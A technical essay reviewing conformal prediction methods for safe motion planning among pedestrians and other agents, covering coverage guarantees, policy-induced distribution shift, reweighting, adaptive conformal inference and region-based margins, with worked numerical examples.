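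In *Signal temporal logic control synthesis among uncontrollable dynamic agents with conformal prediction*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take the maximum over all agents as well as all steps. Instead of using optimisation, they divide each error by the largest error that the predictor made for the same agent and step on the training data. Their first case study controls the temperature of a hall next to two meeting rooms that other people heat as they like. Dividing the errors this way took 0.007 seconds, compared with 2.82 seconds for the optimisation, and gave regions of similar shape. In the second case study, a robot follows another robot. With a target of 85 percent, the regions forecast at the start covered 91.3 percent of new cases in the hall and 85.4 percent for the robot.

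The single score needs far less data than the union bound. For N agents over T steps with tolerance γ, the union bound needs at least (TN − γ)/γ trajectories to give a finite margin, while the single score needs at least (1 − γ)/γ. With five pedestrians, 20 steps and a tolerance of 5 percent, the union bound needs 1,999 trajectories and the single score needs 19. A margin based on only 19 trajectories would be poor, but the designer can use the rest of the data to make it reliable. The score assumes that each calibration scene contains the same number of agents as the scene ahead, but on real streets that number varies. Lindemann and colleagues left the case of an arbitrary number of agents to future work.

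### What one calibration set is worth

The 95 percent in these results is an average over calibration sets, so the margin from any one set may hold for a new case with a probability above or below 95 percent. This probability is called the margin's *coverage*, and its distribution across calibration sets is known.

Let F(r) be the probability that a new error is at most r. The coverage of the margin is then F(C). If the errors are independent draws from a continuous distribution, applying F to each of them gives K numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. F(C) is the p-th smallest of these, and the p-th smallest of K uniform numbers follows a beta distribution. In the form given in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026),

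coverage ~ Beta(K + 1 − ℓ, ℓ), with ℓ = ⌊(K + 1)γ⌋,

where these brackets mean rounding down. The mean is (K + 1 − ℓ)/(K + 1), the same p/(K + 1) as in the counting proof. The averaged guarantee controls only this mean, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, while the lower tail of the distribution shows how often an unlucky calibration set will occur.

For K = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, coverage follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. One calibration set in a hundred gives coverage below about 93.3 percent. With only 100 trajectories, that threshold drops to about 89 percent, which a designer could probably still accept.

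Small tolerances are more troublesome. At γ = 0.0025, the minimum of 399 trajectories makes C the largest error in the set. Its coverage falls short of 99.75 percent if all 399 errors are below the true 99.75th percentile, which has probability 0.9975³⁹⁹, or 37 percent. So more than a third of teams that collected the minimum amount of data would get a margin that fails more often than they intended. To be 95 percent confident that the largest error is a large enough margin, a team needs 1,197 trajectories. For a tolerance of one in a million, the minimum is about one million trajectories, and 95 percent confidence requires about three million.

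Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to get a guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn. The designer chooses a slightly higher rank, so that an unlucky set still gives enough coverage. In the example with 1,000 trajectories and a 5 percent tolerance, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution raises the rank from 951 to 966 for 99 percent confidence. There is also a simpler formula, which runs the ordinary method with γ replaced by

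γ − √(ln(1/β) / 2K),

where β is the accepted probability of an unlucky set. Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues give this version in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, where they tighten constraints against random disturbances in much the same way. Vovk calls it somewhat crude, and for small tolerances that is an understatement. In the same example it raises the rank to 999. At γ = 0.0025 and 99 percent confidence it needs more than 368,000 trajectories to give any finite margin, although the largest of 1,840 errors would do.

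### An earlier highway planner

Before Lindemann and colleagues' work, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues presented a planner with this stronger kind of guarantee in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. It combines MPC with a predictor for highway traffic. From more than 140,000 three-second segments of driving on the US-101 highway, they selected 17 typical manoeuvres so that every recorded segment is close to one of them. A network uses 21 features of the scene, such as the gap to the vehicle in front, to score each manoeuvre between 0 and 1. The planner avoids every manoeuvre that scores above a threshold.

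The dangerous mistake is to rule out the manoeuvre that the driver then performs. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold for each manoeuvre at the lowest score the network gave it on held-out examples where a driver performed it. With 15,946 held-out examples, they could say with 99 percent confidence that the predictor would rule out the true manoeuvre less than 0.19 percent of the time. With 63,786 examples, the bound fell to 0.039 percent. On separate data, the corresponding error rates were 0.093 and 0.016 percent.

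They also tried a conformal version, calibrated on 23,919 trajectories. At all seven tolerances they tested, the miss rate was slightly above the target, for instance 10.16 percent instead of 10 and 0.060 percent instead of 0.04. An averaged guarantee allows this, and because all seven results rest on the same calibration set, a single mildly unlucky draw could account for them. Rare manoeuvres were a bigger problem. At a tolerance of 1 percent, the margins on the network's scores ranged from 0.147 for some manoeuvres to 0.995 for others. The scores only run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.995 the planner can hardly ever rule the manoeuvre out.

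Chen and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulated trials of 20 seconds each, with three to seven other vehicles. There were seven frontal or side collisions and 20 rear-end ones. The simulated drivers picked their manoeuvres at random from those the predictor considered possible, so missed manoeuvres can hardly explain the crashes. In almost every case, other vehicles had boxed the car in and left it with no safe plan. Chen and colleagues note that drivers who choose at random do this more often than real ones would. Even so, the trials show that a planner can be left without a safe plan even when the predictor covers every manoeuvre the other drivers might make.

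### Coverage in a particular situation

Coverage is also an average over situations, so it can be much lower for some people than for others. Suppose that 90 of every 100 pedestrians at a crossing are adults and 10 are children, and that the margin covers every adult but only half the children. Overall coverage is still the promised 95 percent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which forecasts that are right for 95 percent of patients might be wrong for every patient under 25.

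A designer would prefer a margin that holds with 95 percent probability in each individual situation, whatever the pedestrian's age, speed and distance from the car, but no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Vovk and, in related work, Lei and Wasserman proved that any method that guarantees it for every possible distribution must produce prediction regions of infinite expected size in almost every situation, except those that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

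The reason is that measurements like speed and distance vary continuously, so the calibration data almost never contain the exact situation the car is in. They may contain similar situations, but without further assumptions, those need not lead to similar behaviour. Suppose the distribution changed only within a tiny neighbourhood of the present situation, so that pedestrians there could end up anywhere. If the neighbourhood were small enough, the calibration data would almost certainly look the same, and the method would return the same region. For that region to be valid under the changed distribution too, it must already be unbounded.

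Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, under which the coverage guarantee must hold for every group that makes up at least a given share s of all cases, instead of for every situation. Raising overall coverage is an easy way to meet it. If a method misses at most a fraction γ of all cases, it misses at most γ/s of the cases in any such group, since at worst all the misses fall there. For 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, the designer can therefore ask for 99.5 percent overall. This makes the regions very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do substantially better. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still describes these results as fundamental limits, and presents newer methods as ways of relaxing the requirement.

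The task becomes feasible if the designer specifies the groups in advance. Vovk's method compares each new case only with calibration cases from the same category, which gives the usual guarantee within each category. At the crossing, adults and children would have separate margins, which requires sensors that can tell them apart and enough recordings of each. At a tolerance of 0.25 percent per step, the designer needs at least 399 trajectories of children, and about three times as many to have confidence in the result.

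### The assumption that nobody reacts

All of these margins, including those for separate groups, require the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. To ensure this, Lindemann and colleagues assume that the ego system's actions do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories, and Yu and colleagues assume the same. In the notation of the crosswalk problem, both replace D(x, y) with a D that does not depend on x.

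They argue that a cautious car will hardly change what pedestrians do. This may be reasonable for a car that stays well away from people, though Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that comes too close to a pedestrian could change the distribution. Both groups point to versions of conformal prediction that tolerate a limited change in the distribution. But the margin determines how close the car comes and how long it waits, and pedestrians watch both when deciding whether to cross. If they respond to the margin, the calibration errors describe how people behaved around the vehicles in the recordings, and the proof no longer covers the car that uses the margin.

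## How reacting agents break the guarantee

Suppose a designer records pedestrians around a test car that keeps a wide, hand-set margin of 1.5 m and drives through the crossing at 5 m/s. People's reactions vary more when a car approaches faster. Some hurry, some stop halfway and some step back. For simplicity, assume the forecast error is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2v metres, where v is the car's speed in m/s. At 5 m/s the errors run from 0 to 1 m, so a margin of 0.9 m covers 90 percent of them. With enough data, conformal prediction will return about that margin.

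The planner now has to keep a margin of 0.9 m instead of 1.5 m, so the car drives through gaps that used to be too tight, at 8 m/s. The errors now run from 0 to 1.6 m, so the margin covers 0.9/1.6 of them, or 56 percent. Coverage fell because the new margin let the car drive in a way that the recordings did not contain. The designer calibrated correctly, and the predictor, the street and the pedestrians have not changed.

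### The circle between margin and behaviour

The designer could measure the errors again at 8 m/s, which gives a margin of 1.44 m, but that margin would change the plan too. In the example, cutting the margin from 1.5 m to 0.9 m raised the speed by 3 m/s, or 0.5 m/s for every 10 cm. If the same rate holds, a margin of 1.44 m slows the car to 5.3 m/s, where 0.95 m would be enough. If the designer then adopts 0.95 m, the car speeds up to 7.7 m/s and the margin covers 62 percent of the errors.

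*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which the designer needs the margin to determine the policy, but needs to know how people behave under that policy to determine the margin. Changing the policy changes the distribution of whole pedestrian trajectories, so the old recordings are no longer exchangeable with the new encounter. In the paper's simulated crossing, two controllers that relied on an outdated calibration lost nearly all their coverage.

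This is a *policy-induced distribution shift*. The rule for how a pedestrian responds to a given situation, written D(x, y) in the crosswalk problem, stays the same, but the new policy puts the pedestrian in different situations.

The problem also arises among robots. In the multi-robot missions in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), changing the margin can even change when the robots evaluate their errors.

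*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second difficulty for decision-making systems in general. Conformal methods can give valid regions for a policy fixed beforehand, but if the designer uses those regions to choose the policy, the new case comes to depend on the calibration data. For example, if the pedestrians in the calibration data are unusually calm, the margin will be small, and the car will then drive boldly and provoke large errors, for which it needs a large margin.

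Statisticians call the general problem *performative prediction*, after a 2020 paper of that title by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, the designer chooses a model's parameters θ, and the data then come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on that choice. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from its use.

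At the crossing, the margin C corresponds to θ. A stable margin must equal 0.18 times the speed it leads to, and only a margin of about 1.18 m, at 6.6 m/s, does. Any larger margin is also valid here, since it slows the car further. So although margin and speed depend on each other, a designer who knew how errors grow with speed could calculate a valid margin on paper. With real pedestrians, nobody knows how errors grow beyond the speeds at which cars have already driven among them.

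### Changes that come from outside

People also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as heavy traffic, fog or the customs of another city. Old calibration data can be misleading then too. The repair is much easier in these cases, because the controller can observe the conditions before it plans, and its plan doesn't change them.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) generate calibration data to match current conditions. They assume that one observable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment varies. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into synthetic samples, to produce prediction errors typical of each value of that quantity. On the road, the controller measures the quantity, draws several hundred synthetic errors and computes its margin from them.

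Synthetic errors differ slightly from real ones, so Rahaman and colleagues add a correction from *robust conformal prediction*, which gives a margin that is valid for every error distribution within a distance r of the calibration distribution. In their experiments, the distance between two distributions is the smallest value for which one can be turned into the other without moving any single error by more than that value. Adding r to the bound therefore covers the worst case. To estimate r, they need some real errors from the conditions in question or, failing that, from the most similar conditions they have seen.

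The test used the ORCA simulator, with one vehicle coming towards the ego car in its own lane and another driving in the next lane. The scene had ten versions, and the sideways positions that the two vehicles steered towards changed gradually from one version to the next. The diffusion model learned from five of the versions, and the controller identified each version by the vehicles' average sideways speed during a short observation period. The tolerance was 10 percent.

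With a fixed set of calibration data, a car that planned only once at the start often broke the safety constraint. Violations still occurred with synthetic errors but no correction. With the correction, coverage held at the 90 percent target in all ten versions and safety was nearly perfect. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions in versions where coverage fell below the target, so good safety results alone would not show that the margins were valid. Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without the synthetic data and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 samples. Rahaman and colleagues consider that fast enough for real-time use, although their simulated car takes a step every eighth of a second.

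They leave shifts caused by the ego car to future work. The robust correction could handle such a shift if the designer knew the right r. In the worked example, going from 5 to 8 m/s multiplies every error by 1.6, so the largest grows by 0.6 m. Adding 0.6 m to the original 0.9 m gives 1.5 m, slightly more than the 1.44 m that 8 m/s requires. But the designer could learn the 0.6 m only by driving at 8 m/s among pedestrians, or by assuming a limit on how strongly they react.

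The choice of distance also matters. Another common measure, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 0.375, since an error below 1 m is certain at 5 m/s and has probability 0.625 at 8 m/s. To guard against every distribution within that distance, the margin would have to cover 127.5 percent (90 plus 37.5) of the calibration errors, which no finite margin can do.

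### Reweighting the old recordings

If the recordings include a few fast approaches, the designer can give those more weight instead of collecting new data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed how to do this in 2019 for *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the response to any given input does not. Reacting pedestrians meet this condition as long as D(x, y) stays the same and only the situations change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that the method requires the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each input, either exactly or as a very accurate estimate.

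Each calibration trajectory i gets a weight w_i, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The new encounter has a weight w of its own, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The margin is the smallest C for which the trajectories with errors up to C carry enough of the total weight:

Σ w_i (over all i with R_i ≤ C) ≥ (1 − γ)(w_1 + … + w_K + w).

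If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary ranking rule.

The weights might seem to require a model of how pedestrians react, but they do not. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the car's choices and the pedestrian's responses. The responses follow the same rule under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and leave only

∏ π_new(u(k) | x(k), y(k)) / π_old(u(k) | x(k), y(k)),

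where each π is the probability with which that policy picks the control u(k) in that situation. The designer wrote both policies and can compute this exactly.

Suppose the old car in the crossing example chose its speed at random, driving at 8 m/s in a tenth of the encounters and at 5 m/s in the rest. The new policy drives at 8 m/s half the time, so each fast recording gets a weight of 5 and each slow one about 0.56. Without the weights, the 90 percent margin is 0.94 m and covers only 76 percent of encounters under the new policy. Weighting the recordings raises the margin to 1.28 m, which covers 90 percent.

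Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this to whole trajectories of several agents when one or more of them change their policies. The weight w depends on how the new encounter turns out, which the controller doesn't know yet. Checking every possible outcome would take far too long, so they give every outcome the largest weight that any outcome in the region could have. They search for that weight using a learned simulation of the new policy. If the search misses the true maximum, the region is too small.

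In the first test, three simulated agents cooperated to cover three landmarks without colliding, and one of them began to favour a particular direction. Ordinary conformal prediction lost up to 20 percentage points of coverage. With reweighting, coverage met the 95 percent target until the agent's bias reached 0.2, then fell below it, but by much less than with ordinary conformal prediction. The prediction region was unbounded for up to 6.6 percent of the test cases.

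The second test was a simulated race with one ego car and two opponents. At the largest policy change, coverage was 93.0 percent with ordinary conformal prediction and 95.5 percent with the reweighted version. The opponents followed fixed racing lines, and the prediction regions included the ego car's own position, so much of the distribution shift probably had little to do with the opponents reacting. Kuipers and colleagues add that when the policy changes too much, the weights can grow so fast that the guarantee becomes trivial.

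All the policies in these tests chose some actions at random, which kept the ratios finite. An optimiser instead returns one control in a given situation, perhaps 5.0 m/s under the old margin and 8.0 m/s under the new one. Every recording of that situation then gets a weight of zero, because the new policy would never pick 5.0 m/s there, and the new encounter gets an infinite weight, because the old policy would never have picked 8.0 m/s.

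Kuipers and colleagues mention that Gaussian noise on the actions would ensure the overlap, but on a car the amount of noise needed would itself be a problem. If both policies add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s to the planned speed, speeds of 5 and 8 m/s are six standard deviations apart, and the new policy is about 66 million times as likely as the old one to choose 8 m/s. Almost no recording would contain such a speed, and any that did would outweigh all the others.

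The ratios also multiply along a plan. If each of ten steps is twice as likely under the new policy, the trajectory has a weight of 1,024. With 1,000 calibration trajectories whose weights average one, the new encounter holds about half of the total weight. Since its error counts as infinite, the margin is infinite at any tolerance below 50 percent.

Prinster and colleagues instead limit the policy so that the weights stay manageable. They start with a policy known to be safe and a more ambitious, untried one. The limited policy can be at most β times as likely as the safe one to take any given action. Raising β moves the system from its old behaviour towards that of the ambitious policy. They set β by reweighting data from the safe policy.

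If a designer estimates the risk of many candidates and picks the boldest one that looks safe, the risk estimate for that candidate will tend to be too low. Prinster and colleagues therefore require every candidate up to and including the chosen one to meet the risk limit, with a conservative adjustment, and prove that the result holds for a finite amount of data. This addresses both difficulties of the circle, because the theory allows the calibration data to determine the policy the system then uses.

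They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. It assumes a stationary environment and a policy whose action probabilities the designer can write down. They set aside policies that come from solving an optimisation problem, which include MPC. Applying the limit to MPC anyway would not help, because no finite β permits an action that the safe policy never takes. If the safe policy is an optimiser that gives one answer per situation, it is the only policy within the limit.

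### Widening the margin after a miss

Reweighting tries to work out the new errors in advance. The controller can also wait and see, since it finds out at every step whether the last forecast was within the margin. Gibbs and Candès turned this into *adaptive conformal inference*, now often called adaptive conformal prediction. It replaces the fixed tolerance γ with a working tolerance γ_t, updated after every step:

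γ_{t+1} = γ_t + η(γ − e_t).

Here e_t is 1 if the true position fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size the designer chooses. The margin at step t is the usual conformal one, computed from past errors with γ_t in place of γ. A miss lowers the working tolerance γ_t, which widens the margin. With a target of 10 percent and η = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, each miss lowers γ_t by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

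The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over T steps,

γ_{T+1} = γ_1 + η(Tγ − number of misses).

The working tolerance can never fall below −η. Once it is negative the method returns an infinite margin, which rules out a miss at that step, and so the tolerance rises again. Putting −η on the left-hand side gives

number of misses ≤ γT + (γ_1 + η)/η.

The second term stays constant as T grows, so its share of the steps shrinks to zero. A similar argument bounds the misses from below, so the long-run miss rate approaches γ.

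The proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from. They may depend on the car's speed, the margin, or everything that has happened so far, so this guarantee still holds when a pedestrian reacts to every adjustment. The other corrections all require stronger assumptions.

But the bound is loose over a short stretch of driving. With γ = γ_1 = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the second term is 21. In an hour at ten steps per second, the first term allows 3,600 misses, so 21 more hardly matter. A five-second crossing has only 50 steps, and the bound allows 26 misses. A larger η tightens the bound, to eight misses at η = 0.05. But the margin then swings more, and Gibbs and Candès warn that the prediction regions may alternate between very small and very large.

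The original demonstration of the adaptive method used daily share prices. The method kept its average coverage over two-year periods close to 90 percent, even for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the financial crisis of 2008, when the fixed method failed. A two-year average may well matter to an analyst, but a pedestrian needs the coverage to hold during the few seconds when the car is near.

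### What the average allows

The misses can all occur in those few seconds. Suppose the car meets someone every 20 seconds, or 200 steps. The person waits for the first 180 steps, and each one-step forecast is off by 2 cm. Then the person sets off while the predictor still forecasts that they will wait, and over the next 20 steps the error grows by 1 cm per step, from 3 cm to 22 cm. The controller uses the rule above with η = 0.005 and computes its margin from the last 150 errors.

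When the person starts to move, the window contains only errors of 2 cm, so the first forecast misses. The second error is larger than any in the window, so that forecast misses too, as do the other 18. The 20 misses lower the working tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01. The forecasts for the next 180 steps all succeed, which raises the tolerance back to exactly 0.1. By then the large errors have left the window, and the next person starts to move.

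The miss rate is exactly 10 percent, as the theorem guarantees, but the margin fails at every step on which somebody moves. A longer window would help in this case because it would include the previous encounter, but it would not help with a person who moved further from the forecast than anyone in the window had.

People's reactions to the car make this pattern more likely. While people wait, prediction errors are small, so the margin shrinks and the car comes closer. If the car's approach prompts them to move, the errors grow just when the margin is too small to cover them. After these misses the car backs off, people settle down and the margin starts to shrink again.

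Rahaman and colleagues also object that the average does not ensure safety at each point in time, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the average as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

### A drone and a flying disc

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) puts the update rule inside an MPC controller. Unlike Lindemann and colleagues' earlier planner, this one lets the other agents' distribution depend on the ego system's trajectory. It also needs no prior recordings, because it learns the margins from the errors it observes as it moves.

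The controller keeps a separate margin for each number of steps ahead. It can check a ten-step forecast only after those ten steps have passed, so it updates each margin using the latest forecast it can check. At 20 steps per second, the margin for the longest forecasts in the experiment reacts half a second late. The safety theorem uses only the one-step forecasts, which have the shortest delay. It assumes that the optimiser always finds a plan, and states that the probability of satisfying the safety constraint, averaged over the run, is at least the target minus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

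No plan could satisfy an infinite margin, so in practice the method caps the margin at the largest error physically possible in one step. It also runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well.

The experiment simulated a drone that had to avoid a thrown Frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each tolerance. For comparison, it tested two other ways of estimating the uncertainty. One resamples past data to get the spread of the forecasts, and the other uses a Kalman filter, which assumes Gaussian errors.

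| | Adaptive conformal | Resampling | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible, tolerance 2.5% | 83.8% | 87.4% | 97.1% |
| Avoided the Frisbee when feasible | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Average closest distance | 2.91 | 14.2 | 5.27 |
| Feasible, tolerance 5% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 97.6% |
| Avoided the Frisbee when feasible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average closest distance | 2.74 | 4.97 | 4.25 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that, at the stricter tolerance, their drone avoided the Frisbee almost every time while keeping about a fifth of the distance that the resampling method kept, so it wasted much less room. But the planning problem had no solution in 16 to 19 percent of cases. The theorem does not apply to those cases, and the success rates exclude them. Dixit and colleagues attribute them to sudden jumps in the margin when the step size is too large, and suggest a backup controller as one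 remedy.

A Frisbee's path also does not depend on where the drone is, so the experiment does not test what happens when the obstacle responds to the margin. It does show that the margins can follow errors that change during a flight, which happened here because a linear predictor was tracking a nonlinear path.

### The case for adapting anyway

Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *AdaptNC*, argue that under distribution shift nobody can generally guarantee exact coverage at every step from finite data, so they aim for the long-run average. This is a reasonable defence, because every method that offers a stronger guarantee has to assume something, such as overlapping policies or a limit on how far the errors can move, and the guarantee no longer holds if the assumption is false. Wei (2024), one of the researchers behind the drone experiment, adds the practical argument in the thesis *Data-Driven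 Safety-Critical Autonomy in Unknown, Unstructured, and Dynamic Environments* that margins that adjust themselves largely remove the need for tuning by hand. The thesis also reports hardware tests of its planning methods on ground and aerial vehicles.

Tumu and colleagues improve the method by adapting the region's shape as well as its size. A steady wind, for example, pushes a drone's errors in one direction, so a circle large enough to cover them wastes space on the other side. Their controller periodically gathers its past errors, gives more weight to recent ones if conditions are changing quickly, and fits a convex shape around the densest part. The old working tolerance doesn't suit the new shape, so the controller reruns the update rule on recent observations before continuing. In three robotic settings, which included agents that switched policies, coverage stayed on target and the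 regions were smaller than with methods that adapt only the size. The coverage target is still an average, however, and smaller regions let the car drive closer to people. Their long-run analysis also assumes that the errors settle into a stable pattern, which is hard to rely on when a car keeps meeting new people.

A controller can also treat a surprising recent error as a warning about a particular agent. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) does this for cars that react to the ego car. When another car's behaviour no longer fits the training data, the controller estimates how far the distribution has shifted and switches to a robust margin for that car. Other cars keep their ordinary margins, so the ego car does not have to treat them all as unpredictable. Prashar reports better safety and less caution in simulated traffic.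 But the controller detects a reaction only after it has begun, when the ego car is already carrying out the manoeuvre that caused it. To avoid that manoeuvre, the planner needs a margin that grows with the boldness of each plan it considers.

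## Margins that depend on the situation and the plan

A fast approach needs more room than a slow one, but a planner that uses the same margin for every plan cannot account for this. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have worked on this problem since 2024. Their first controller used a single margin for all situations, and their latest looks up a different margin for each kind of plan.

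### One margin and a safety filter

In *SPARC*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulate a car and one pedestrian at a crosswalk. Every tenth of a second, a small neural network predicts how far the pedestrian will move in the next tenth. Its inputs are the past and present states of both, so the forecast depends on the car's position and speed but not on its plan. Conformal prediction bounds the forecast error separately along and across the road, giving a box around the pedestrian's predicted position.

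SPARC does not plan ahead. It is a safety filter that adjusts the speed another program proposes. The filter relies on a *control barrier function* h(x), which is positive while the car is safe and zero at the limit. Here h is the distance from the car to the nearest point of the box, minus 1 m. The filter permits only controls for which

dh/dt ≥ −β(h),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. With β(h) = 2h, for example, a car 5 m from the limit may approach it at up to 10 m/s, and a car 0.5 m away at up to 1 m/s. At the limit the car may not approach any further, so h stays at or above zero, at least until the next forecast moves the box. If the pedestrian's next position is inside the box, the car keeps its distance.

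In 100,000 simulated trials, a car without the filter hit the pedestrian 11.20 percent of the time. A filter that relied on the forecast with no margin lowered the rate only to 10.80 percent. With the box, the rate fell to 4.21 percent at a tolerance of 50 percent and to 1.62 percent at a tolerance of 15 percent.

Wang and colleagues' guarantee limits the probability that the next step is unsafe. As evidence that it holds in practice, they report that the share of crashes the filter fails to prevent is 14.46 percent (1.62 divided by 11.20), which is below 15 percent. But this share is not the probability that the guarantee limits.

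The box also seems to cover less than the intended 85 percent of errors. In the simulator, the pedestrian's random motion has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s along the road and 2 m/s across it. At a tolerance of 15 percent, the bounds were 0.75 and 2.86. Each is roughly 1.44 standard deviations, which covers 85 percent of Gaussian errors along a single axis. The simulator draws the motion along each axis independently, so both errors stay within their bounds only about 72 percent of the time.

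The calibration data came from a car that drove each run at a constant speed, which the simulator picked at random between 0 and 15 m/s. A filtered car slows down and speeds up, so its encounters are not exchangeable with the recorded ones, and SPARC does not correct for this. SPARC also applies the same box at every speed. Wang and colleagues mention a grid of separate margins as a possible extension.

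### A margin for each region

Wang, Gao and Yin (2025) used such a grid in *Learning-Based Conformal Tube MPC for Safe Control in Interactive Multi-Agent Systems*, the first version of the paper on chance-constrained neural MPC. Its network predicted the pedestrian's next action, with an error bound that depended on the grid cell containing the car and pedestrian. The controller computed every position the pedestrian could reach by repeatedly taking actions within those bounds, and the plan had to avoid them all. These positions form a tube that can widen at every step. This version did not correct the bounds for a change of policy, and it described its calibration as only approximately valid.

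Wang and colleagues replaced most of this in the version published in *Nonlinear Analysis: Hybrid Systems* in June 2026. A recurrent network now predicts the pedestrian's whole path from the current states and the planned speeds, so the controller no longer needs a tube. The margin depends on both the current situation and the plan, and it includes a correction for the change of policy.

Wang and colleagues divide the space of the predictor's possible inputs into regions and sort the calibration examples by region. Each region has its own margin for every step of the horizon, and a plan gets the margins of the region it falls in.

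Within a region, the inputs in the recordings may still differ from those the new policy produces. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the distribution of errors changes gradually. For any two inputs x and x′ in the same region,

d_TV(P(R | x), P(R | x′)) ≤ L_R ‖x − x′‖,

where R is the prediction error at a given step, d_TV is the total variation distance and L_R is a constant. Let Δ be the region's diameter, the largest distance between any two inputs in it. Then no two error distributions in the region differ by more than

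δ = L_R · Δ.

To allow for this, the designer uses the (1 − γ + δ) quantile of the region's calibration errors instead of the (1 − γ) quantile. If the tolerance γ is 0.15 and δ is 0.10, the margin must cover 95 percent of the calibration errors instead of 85 percent.

The proof is short. Let A be the event that the error exceeds the margin. The probability of A in the calibration data is an average of P(A | x′) over the recorded inputs x′, and its probability under the new policy is an average of P(A | x) over the inputs x that this policy produces. By the definition of total variation distance, P(A | x) and P(A | x′) never differ by more than δ, so the two averages don't either. The ranking rule ensures that P_cal(A) ≤ γ − δ, and therefore

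P_new(A) ≤ P_cal(A) + δ ≤ (γ − δ) + δ = γ.

In the numerical example, the margin fails in at most 5 percent of cases like the recorded ones. Changing the policy adds at most 10 percentage points, so the upper bound becomes 15 percent.

The argument still works if the new policy always produces the same input x, so the coverage holds in each individual situation. Vovk, and also Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without assumptions. Their proofs rely on behaviour that changes abruptly within a tiny neighbourhood, which a finite L_R rules out.

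In the crossing example, errors ranged evenly from 0 to 0.2v metres at speed v. In a region from 8 to 8.8 m/s, L_R is 0.125 per m/s and the width is 0.8 m/s, so δ is 0.10. In the worst case, all the recordings come from a car at 8 m/s and the new policy always drives at 8.8 m/s. The ordinary 85 percent margin is then 1.36 m and covers only 77 percent of the new errors, while the corrected margin of 1.52 m covers 86 percent.

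The correction works only while δ is smaller than γ. When they are equal, the required quantile reaches 100 percent and the margin becomes infinite. A single region from 5 to 8 m/s would have a δ of 0.6, far above the tolerance of 0.15. Five regions would be enough if each region's top speed were 10 percent above its lowest.

Stricter tolerances need many more regions. For a tolerance of one in a thousand, with half of it set aside for δ, the same range of speeds needs 941 regions, and each region needs at least 1,999 recordings to give a finite margin. The total is nearly 1.9 million recordings, even though only one number varies in this example.

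Wang and colleagues credit the rule for raising the quantile to *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022). That paper's result is more general and requires no assumption about how the examples depend on each other, but it gives a weaker bound here. For independent examples at distance δ from the new case, it limits the loss of coverage to 2δ − δ². At δ = 0.10 the loss could be as much as 19 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin would guarantee only 76 percent. The short proof avoids the factor of two because it assumes that the calibration errors in a region all follow one distribution and that the new encounter is independent of them.

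A bound based on total variation distance may also overstate the loss of coverage, because that distance takes every possible event into account, while the margin depends only on how often errors exceed a given size. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead bounds the loss with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. If errors at one speed were always a whole number of millimetres and errors at another always fell halfway between two whole numbers, the total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance could be tiny. In the crossing example the two distances are equal, so the designer would gain nothing by switching.

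### Searching while the margin changes

A margin that depends on the plan jumps whenever the plan moves from one region to another. Gradient-based optimisers cannot handle such jumps, so Wang and colleagues use two nested loops. The inner loop keeps the margins fixed and improves the plan through a series of linear approximations. The outer loop then looks up the margins for the improved plan and checks whether the plan satisfies them.

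The search can end in three ways:

- The new plan violates its own margins. The controller discards it and returns the previous plan.
- The new plan satisfies its margins, and none of them is smaller than before. The controller returns the new plan at once.
- A further round lowers the cost by no more than a chosen amount ε. The controller returns the plan it had before that round.

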